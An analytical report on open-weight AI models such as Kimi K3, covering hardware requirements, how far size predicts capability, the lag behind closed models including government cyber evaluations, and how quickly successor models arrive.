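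Moving the experts affects only the model's speed, not its answers. K3 always reasons before it replies, and in Hyperstack's test it used 135 tokens to introduce itself in one sentence. Generating that many tokens on the laptop would take almost seven minutes. K2.5 is more practical because it has fewer active parameters. According to Willison, one user got about 1.7 tokens per second on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. A server with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory is a third option for K3, faster than a drive but slower than accelerators.

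### Most people download much smaller models

People usually download models that are tiny compared with K3. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

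A few downloads of very large models are enough to cause this difference. If 49 people download a model with 400 million parameters and one person downloads a model with a trillion, the mean size is 20.4 billion parameters and the median is still 400 million. DeepSeek-R1, a very large model with as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, received 2.8% of the downloads of recent models in the study's last year.

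The study also covers programs that generate images, recognise speech or sort text, so its median doesn't describe a typical language model. Text generators made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch some models repeatedly without using them, while a hosting company can download K3 once and serve it to thousands of people.

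Language researchers use models that are larger than the median download but still small. For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the models used in 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026. In a manual check of 100 papers, about 95% of the extracted models were correct. Of the 20,191 papers that used an open-weight model of known size, 60% used at least one with 7 billion parameters, and 23% used one with 70 billion. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were the most common, making up 44% of all mentions with a known size.

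Hardware is probably one reason researchers choose smaller models. An experiment may need thousands of runs, and the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up only 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Dong and colleagues also found that a few institutions account for much of the use of models above 70 billion parameters, and for a smaller share of the use of smaller models. But nearly half of the papers since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which researchers can use without hardware of their own.

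### Using K3 without owning the hardware

One company with enough accelerators can serve Moonshot's open-weight model K3 to anyone with an internet connection, and the user needs only a phone or a cheap laptop. When Moonshot published the weights, most of K3's hosts on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. NVIDIA lists five services that offer Qwen3.8-Max, which is almost as large as K3.

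Hosting companies can also let customers modify a model. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further on Fireworks AI's hosting systems. A developer can therefore adapt a trillion-parameter model without owning a cluster, but still has to pay for the extra training.

K3's size therefore restricts private use much more than use in general. A hospital that can't send patient records to another company may have to buy the hardware or choose a smaller model. Someone who wants to misuse K3 unobserved faces the same barrier, since a host can keep records, refuse requests or close an account.

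Renting accelerators lowers this barrier but doesn't remove it. Hyperstack estimates that a customer could get K3 running on 32 rented H100s in 52 minutes for about $55, with most of the money spent while the weights download. The customer then controls the model but not the machines, which the cloud company still controls. Renting the machines for a year at the same rate would cost about $560,000, so renting suits short projects better than a permanent private service.

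### When smaller models catch up

People who want to run a model at home can also wait for a smaller one that performs as well. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, and the models had at most about 33 billion parameters.

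Epoch AI compared the small models with leading closed ones on two sets of exam questions, an index that combines several tests, and a ranking based on users' votes. On the index, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 just under eight months later, at the end of July 2025.

Epoch AI points out that the real delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for well-known tests. The estimate is also more than a year old. If the delay has stayed the same, a model that fits on a gaming card should match the best models of July 2026 on such tests between January and July 2027. K3 was somewhat behind the best closed models when it came out, so a small model could reach K3's scores sooner.

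## How much does size say about capability?

Larger open models tend to score higher on tests, especially tests of knowledge, but size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Among models from the same developer that differ mainly in size, doubling the parameters has improved capability about as much as one or two months of general progress in AI. A newer model can therefore be better than an older one of the same size, or even twice the size.

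### Evidence that larger models do better

Sugiura and colleagues tested nine open-weight models of various sizes on financial exams. Their benchmark, JFinBench, has 321 questions from six Japanese certification exams held between May and August 2026, after all the training cutoffs that developers had reported. Each model took the whole test three times without web access or other tools. The correlation between total parameters and average score was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect rising linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

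Nine models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.96. The correlation also depends heavily on Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are almost three times as large as any of the others.

| Total parameters | Models | Average score without tools | Average score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 | 81.7% | 92.0% |
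| About 1 trillion | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large 4 | 59.8% | 78.7% |
| Less than 1 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 61.1% | 85.2% |

The only sign that size helped comes from the two K3 models. Among the rest, the trillion-parameter models did slightly worse on average than the smaller ones. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so the two amount to little more than one data point. K3 also differs from the trillion-parameter models in more than size. It uses two to three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2.6 or Mistral Large 4, and Moonshot built it later than K2.6, with better methods.

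The exams mostly test knowledge, which is where size should help most. Missing knowledge was the most common cause of wrong answers, and pure calculation errors were rare. When the models could search the web and run programs, the smaller ones gained the most. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 73.1% to 91.5%, slightly above K3's 91.0%. The comparison is a little uneven because Sugiura and colleagues report each model's best result from up to three agent programs.

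Models that one developer releases together are better evidence, because they are the same age and usually share most of their methods. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes in July 2024. Epoch AI scored the 8-billion-parameter version at 118.4, the 70-billion version at 125.7 and the 405-billion version at 128.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. These are dense models, so the larger ones also used more computation per token and in training.

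Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, come closer to isolating the effect of total parameters. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but both use 17 billion per token. Maverick scored 133.5 and Scout 128.9, although Epoch AI estimates that Maverick took about half as much computation to train as Scout. Extra experts therefore seem to have helped even without more active parameters, which fits Moonshot's experiments with different numbers of experts. However, this is only one pair of models, and index scores can easily be off by a few points.

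In these comparisons, each doubling of total parameters came with a gain of 0.9 to 2.5 points. The smallest gain per doubling was between the two largest Llama 3.1 models. According to Epoch AI, the highest score of any model has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month. The gain per doubling was therefore equal to roughly one to two months of progress at the frontier.

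### Better models without more parameters

K3.1 Pro scored 83.4% on JFinBench without tools, 3.5 points more than K3, although both have 2.8 trillion parameters. It improved on four of the six exams and stayed about the same on the other two, including the tax accountant exam, which is the hardest. It also cost about 40% less per question. Some of the gain could be chance, since K3's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Sugiura and colleagues attribute the gain to further training, but Moonshot also changed some of the model's attention layers.

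DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is stronger evidence against relying on size. It beat K2.6, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4 by at least 11 points, with about half as many parameters as each. Being newer can't fully explain its lead, because Mistral Large 4 came out the same month and scored 58.2%.

Moonshot improved its earlier models without making them larger. Epoch AI gave K2 Thinking 145.6 points in November 2025, K2.5 148.2 in January 2026 and K2.6 151.6 in April, and all three have about a trillion parameters. A six-point rise in five and a half months is equivalent to about 13 points a year, almost exactly the pace of the frontier. In the same data, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 145.8, slightly more than K2 Thinking, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

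Some of this progress came from teaching models to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 has the same number of parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but its May 2025 version scored about 9 points higher than the original V3. By the estimate above, a model would have to be at least 12 times as large to gain as much from size alone.

### How good was K3 when it came out?

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks at launch. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best widely available model, on 12. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests, K3 came third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also wrote that K3 was still behind those two models overall.

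Twenty-four of the 35 benchmarks tested either vision or work as an agent, in which a model uses tools over many steps. None tested cybersecurity, biology or very long texts, and scaling01 did not consider any of the mathematics tests serious. On FrontierMath, a separate test of advanced mathematics, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Using early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, scaling01 calculated an unofficial capability score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi pointed out that this was exactly on the trend for Chinese models and argued that K3 was about as good as one would expect from a new Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 also doubted that size would break the trend. Progress had clearly sped up once in the previous five years, with the first reasoning models, and perhaps again with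 better agents, and neither change had to do with size.

The record of the trillion-parameter Kimi models supports this view. If they had kept improving at the same pace after K2.6, a model of that size would have scored about 154.8 by mid-July. K3 scored 0.7 points more, with 2.7 times as many parameters. The uncertainty in both scores is much larger than that difference, so K3's size could have added several points or nothing.

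Moonshot may still have needed a larger model just to stay on the trend, if it could not keep improving a trillion-parameter model at that pace. It argued something similar when it explained why it had built K3. To settle the question, someone would have to train a smaller model with K3's methods and data, and nobody has published such a comparison.

A test that thezvi describes suggests that K3's initial training was further behind than its overall score. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked at how well K3 solved mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, and placed the quality of its initial training about halfway between Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November. The midpoint is late August 2025, almost eleven months before K3's launch. Greenblatt put K3 about eight months behind because he thought it also had some other advantages. Later training, including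 on the outputs of stronger models, probably made up part of the difference.

### Measuring how far behind open models are

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. To measure it across many tests, researchers first have to combine the results into a single score. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method developed for school exams. It gives each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that

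probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Software finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the successes and failures. CAISI converts the results to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest general-purpose open model at the time, scored 800 on this scale in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

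Epoch AI's index works in a similar way. Even with a good index, the lag of open models behind closed ones depends on which dates are compared. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.0. Gemini 3 Pro followed on 18 November with 153.5, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. If these were the only models, K2.6's lag would be more than eight months counted from the release of GPT-5, which it passed, but only five months counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score higher than K2.6.

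Epoch AI counts from the later date and allows for uncertainty. It recalculates all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it does better in at least 5% of these samples. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found how long ago closed models had moved clearly ahead of that level. The lag averaged four months, or six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

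The average difference in scores over the same period was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Closed models improve by 14 points a year, so they take almost seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023, or 3.5 before rounding down. The increase to four months is not good evidence that open models have fallen further behind, because the earlier estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI calculated it slightly differently. The lag also varies a lot over time. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, but OpenAI's first reasoning models opened a large gap again a few months later.

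Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, after K3's release, the best open model was five points behind on Epoch AI's index. It also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 166 points by late October and was still behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If K3's score stayed near 155.5, it was more than ten points behind the best closed models by then. K3.1 Pro later made up some of the difference. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's new Ergo 177 days behind.

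The lag therefore grows by a day for every day without a better open model, then drops when one comes out. An estimate made just after a major open release, such as K3's, will usually be below the average lag.

### The gap in cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the lag in cyber capabilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

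AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, ranging in difficulty from beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

The second was a set of simulated computer networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks.

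GLM-5.2 did better on both kinds of test than V4-Pro, which had the most parameters of any general-purpose open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Outside cybersecurity, though, the two models' scores were usually within a few points of each other, and V4-Pro was slightly ahead on CAISI's private programming test.

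AISI and CAISI then tested K3 together, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. They found that K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of "The Last Ones", out of 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
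| Score for turning known flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | not given |
| Flaws through which the model could run any code it chose, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

The single full completion means that K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without human help, once someone has given it initial access. But "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

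*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, describes a set of long hacking tasks on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and K3 had solved some by the summer. Irregular thinks K3 has most of the necessary knowledge and is held back mainly by being unreliable over long operations.

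K3's lead among open models in this field didn't last. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. K3 was still the largest open model, so the largest was again not the most capable.

### Why the estimates disagree

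| Estimate | Basis | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capability index, average since 2023 | Best available each day | 3.5 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, some private | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capability index, average since January | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Nine benchmarks, some private | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
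| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, unofficial score | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier scores of closed models | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

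Capability estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. scaling01's two estimates for K3 use the same method and the same month, but one is more than three times the other. Coding and short agent tasks, which open models are relatively good at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. K3.1 Pro's standing against GPT-6 Astra also varies by task. It leads by 65.7% to 58.2%, by Moonshot's figures, on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, but it was about ten points behind on the Japanese financial exams.

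The trend also depends on which tasks are measured. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on that date. But when Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. The date in the title was therefore more of a warning about relying on one index than a serious forecast. On 3 December, Raschka still found a lag of about three months.

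Developers can also train models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro was about as good as models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, included some that are not public, and found a lag of eight months. V4-Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on a public programming test, but 16 points behind on CAISI's private one. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and says its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

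Even carefully chosen public tests may not match people's experience of using a model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that K3 scored higher overall than Fable 5 on four agent benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. This mismatch arose partly because Anthropic's software around the model was better and partly because developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble public tests.

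Closed models that nobody outside the company can use are another source of error. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available to selected organisations from April 2026, and K3 had not matched it by July. scaling01 calculated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level about 7 to 12 months after its release. This forward-looking lag is longer than the usual backward-looking one, which measures only how long ago closed models reached K3's level.

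Companies also finish models well before announcing them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Open developers also test and prepare their models before release, but apparently for less time, so the lag between closed and open models is probably longer when measured from the end of training than from release.

Some disagreements come from comparing different groups of models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This figure does not measure how far behind open models are, because some Chinese models are closed and many of the best open models were American or French until 2025.

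At the other extreme, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote after K3's launch that the gap between the two countries was now close to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. This fairly describes K3's results on front-end coding and on the Artificial Analysis index, but not its results in cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. For general capability, a lag of four to six months is the better estimate, and up to eight is plausible for abilities that public benchmarks don't measure well.

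### Predicting what the next open model can do

Epoch AI's data from October 2025 allow a simple test of whether parameter count predicts capability. The table lists eight open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128.1 |
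| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 132.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 671 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | 109 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 128.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | 400 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 April 2025 | 235 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 135.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 671 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
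| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 134.8 |

Eight models make 28 pairs. The newer model scores higher in 20 of the 27 pairs with different release dates, and the larger model scores higher in 16 of the 25 pairs with different sizes. The model trained with more compute scores higher in only 11 of 27, which makes training compute a worse guide than a coin toss. The sample is small and some scores are nearly equal, so the difference between release date and size could be due to chance.

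Training compute predicts scores poorly mainly because of Llama 3.1 405B, which used by far the most compute and has the lowest score. Excluding it, the model trained with more compute scores higher in 11 of 20 pairs. Compute is a better guide when models are about the same age and their developers use similar methods, as in the Llama 3.1 family. Across several years, improvements in methods can easily outweigh a tenfold difference in compute. Outsiders also have to estimate compute for most models.

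MiniMax M4 will be a useful test of whether size or release date better predicts capability. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, almost the same number as K3, but came out 140 days later. Based on size alone, it should match the score of about 155.5 that scaling01 calculated for K3 on Epoch AI's index. Progress of 14 points a year since K3's release would raise that to about 161. A score near 161 would be further evidence that release date predicts capability better than size does.

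Neither prediction would be much help in estimating a specific skill. Nobody could have worked out from K3's parameter count or release date that it would complete a 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, or that it would fail to gain full control through any of 41 software flaws. Direct testing can measure such skills, and it can be quick. AISI and CAISI published their first results for K3 a week after its launch and four days before the weights came out. They could test it that early because Moonshot was already offering the model online, but they had time for only a few tests.

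A test result is also closer to a minimum than a limit on what a model can do. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open models because it did not look for the best way to use each one. Web access and a terminal raised the nine open models' JFinBench scores by 9.5 to 29.9 points, and Moonshot's further training improved K3 within a few months. Anyone who relies on a test of an open-weight model therefore has to repeat it when better tools or further-trained versions appear, even if the parameter count stays the same.

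## How soon do successors arrive, compared with the time plans take?

Since the spring of 2024, a larger open-weight model has come out about every eight months on average. The most capable open model has changed more often, roughly every ten weeks. A three-month plan based on the largest open model will probably finish before a larger one comes out, but two or three larger ones will probably come out during an 18-month plan.

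A successor can be a larger model, the same model trained further, or a smaller model that performs about as well. A larger successor may need new hardware, while a further-trained one usually runs on the same machines as its predecessor. A smaller one can give the same abilities to people who couldn't run the original.

### Larger models

According to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026), DeepSeek published V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, so the recent tenures can be given in days.

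| Record-holder | Tenure |
|---|---|
| Arctic | 246 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 197 days |
| Kimi K2 | 287 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 days |
| Kimi K3 | 131 days so far, as of 5 December 2026 |

The four completed tenures average 206 days, or 6.8 months. This average excludes K3, whose tenure is still running after 131 days. Counting those 131 days as a completed tenure would lower the average to 191 days, and successors would seem to arrive faster only because K3's tenure was cut off early in the calculation.

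Ignoring K3 isn't quite right either, because 131 days without a larger model are evidence about the pace. A standard solution is to count all the days but only the tenures that have ended:

mean tenure = total days observed ÷ completed tenures = 955 ÷ 4 = 239 days

The mean tenure is therefore 7.8 months. The formula assumes that a record-holder is equally likely to lose the record on any day, however long it has held it, which is only roughly true. The estimate also rests on only four completed tenures, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean is wide, from about 3 to 29 months. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 may have briefly held the record before K3, and counting that extra change would lower the mean to 6.3 months.

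### The same model, trained further

Moonshot's Kimi models show how often one developer updates a model. Willison gives dates for the early releases, and CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) covers K2.6. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts models, began offering K2.7 Code on 12 June.

| Model | Available | Days since previous release | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
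| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | | |
| K2-0905 | early September 2025 | 56 | Accepts inputs twice as long |
| K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 62 | Reasons before answering |
| K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 82 | Accepts images |
| K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 83 | Higher general capability |
| K2.7 Code | 12 June 2026 | 53 | Specialised in programming |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 45 | New, larger model |
| K3.1 Pro | early November 2026 | about 100 | Much more reinforcement learning |

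Moonshot released seven successors to K2 in about 480 days, an average of one every 69 days. Six of them were the same size as their predecessors. K2.7 Code replaced K2.6 only for programming, and excluding it raises the average gap to 80 days.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 cost at launch.

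DeepSeek similarly published a new version of V4-Pro in mid-August, less than four months after the original. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) lists it at 1.7 trillion parameters, up from 1.6 trillion. The increase didn't affect the size record because K3 was already much larger.

### Smaller models that perform as well

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Two much larger models scored 53. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, was then about two months old. The new version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with more than sixty times as many parameters as the Qwen model, was a few days old.

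At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 13.5 GB, so it fits on a good laptop. The new V4-Pro is an 893 GB download. Someone who planned around V4-Pro's hardware requirements would have badly underestimated how many people could soon run a model with that score.

The same thing happened within Alibaba's range. Alibaba published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 in August, and by November it had the 180-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives the smaller model 320 points on another of its indices and the larger one 318.

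Two models with the same index score can still differ in other ways, and the smaller one probably knows fewer facts. Smaller successors also don't come out in a regular series, so we can't calculate a mean arrival time. The best general figure is still Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one gaming graphics card.

### How long a model stays the most capable

Any of these successors can take the lead in capability. The table shows the best open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on release dates and scores Epoch AI published in May 2026. A fuller list might add a model or two.

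| Most capable open model | Released | Score | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 58 days |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 129 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 57 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 70 days |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 13 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | at least 38 days, to 28 May |

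The most capable open model changed five times in exactly a year, or once every 73 days on average. K2 was the largest open model for most of that year, but the much smaller Qwen3-235B was the most capable for four months.

Some of these leads are too small to be certain. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less than a point ahead of Qwen3-235B, but the confidence interval for its score is nine points wide. The leader can also change when an index's tests change. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put K2.6 two points ahead of V4-Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a later version of the same index, on which V4-Pro had beaten every earlier open model, including K2.6.

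yaroslavvb counted 23 open models that had each led all earlier ones by 17 June 2026. If the first of them came out in 2023, the lead changed every six to eight weeks, slightly faster than on Epoch AI's index.

The lead changes even faster when closed models are included. By Epoch AI's scores, it changed six times between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about once every 43 days. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a leading model every 51 days on average since late 2025. The average gap between leading releases was 213 days in the period before reasoning models and 120 days in the next.

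### How long plans take

A first safety evaluation can take as little as a week, as it did for K3, but developers usually take longer to prepare a model for release. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Safety testing was only part of the work in that period, so 114 days is closer to an upper limit for the testing than a typical figure.

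The time needed to patch software depends on how many organisations have to act. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix newly discovered flaws within two weeks if attackers were already exploiting them, and allowed six months for older flaws. A campaign that also includes private companies, hospitals and small towns will usually take longer, since no single agency can set a deadline for all of them.

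Three months would be quick for a public procurement. European Union rules normally give bidders at least 30 days to respond to a large open tender, and the buyer also has to write the requirements, compare the bids and sign a contract.

Laws take the longest. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The models its drafters had in mind will keep getting older until then.

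The EU's AI Act shows how much time can pass before a law even enters into force. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when the largest general-purpose open model was mT5, with 13 billion parameters. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 and let the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Eleven models set a new size record between the proposal and the start of fines. Four of them did so after the law entered into force, the last being K3, six days before fines could begin.

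### Estimating the number of successors

A simple division gives the number of successors to expect while a plan is under way:

expected successors = lead time ÷ mean time between successors

For an 18-month plan and the size record, the ratio is 18 ÷ 7.8, or 2.3. The last column shows the ratio if successors take twice as long to arrive as they have so far.

| Successor | Mean time between successors | Expected in 3 months | Expected in 18 months | Expected in 18 months at half the pace |
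|---|---|---|---|---|
| New largest open model | 7.8 months | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| New most capable open model | 2.4 months | 1.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| New Kimi model | 2.3 months | 1.3 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

An expected number below one is easier to use as a probability. If successors arrive at random at a steady average rate,

probability of at least one successor = 1 − e^(−expected successors)

At the present pace, the chance of a new size record is about 32% within three months and 90% within 18 months. At half that pace, the chances fall to 17% and 68%. The chance that a new open model becomes the most capable within three months is 71% at the present pace, so even a short plan that depends on which model is best may be out of date before it is finished.

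These estimates agree fairly well with the recent past. Of the three-month periods since Arctic's release, 42% included a new size record, compared with the formula's 32%. Every 18-month period included two or three records. This is a weak test, because the periods overlap and the mean was calculated from the same few releases.

Successors could easily arrive more slowly over the next 18 months. If K3 still holds the record on 27 July 2027, the mean tenure will have risen to 9.8 months, and the expected number of larger models during an 18-month plan will be 1.8 instead of 2.3. The safety conditions that MiniMax and DeepSeek have set for publishing weights could also delay releases. But the pace would have to fall a lot before planners could safely assume that no successor would appear within 18 months. Even if successors took three times as long to arrive, there would be more than a 50%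 chance of a larger open model in that time, and the capability lead would be expected to change 2.5 times.

### Old weights stay usable

An open model remains usable after its successor arrives. Anyone who has downloaded K2 can keep running it for as long as they have the hardware, even if Moonshot deletes its own copy. The risks last just as long, since the version of K3 that once completed a simulated attack on a computer network will still be able to do so after Moonshot has moved on to other models.

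However, companies can withdraw hosted versions of open models quickly. Moonshot AI's *Model List* shows that the company stopped serving the K2 series on 25 May 2026, including K2 Thinking, which was less than seven months old. Moonshot AI retired K2.5 on 31 August, seven months after its release, and requests for it then returned an error message.

Other hosts can replace models even faster. Baseten, an American hosting company, stopped offering K2 Thinking on its shared service four months after the model came out. It recommended K2.5 as a replacement, but its *Model API Deprecation Notice* also invited customers to ask for a dedicated copy of the old model. Cloudflare announced that from 30 May it would automatically send requests for K2.5 to K2.6, which cost more. A buyer who needs the same model for several years should run the weights privately or have a host guarantee that exact version.

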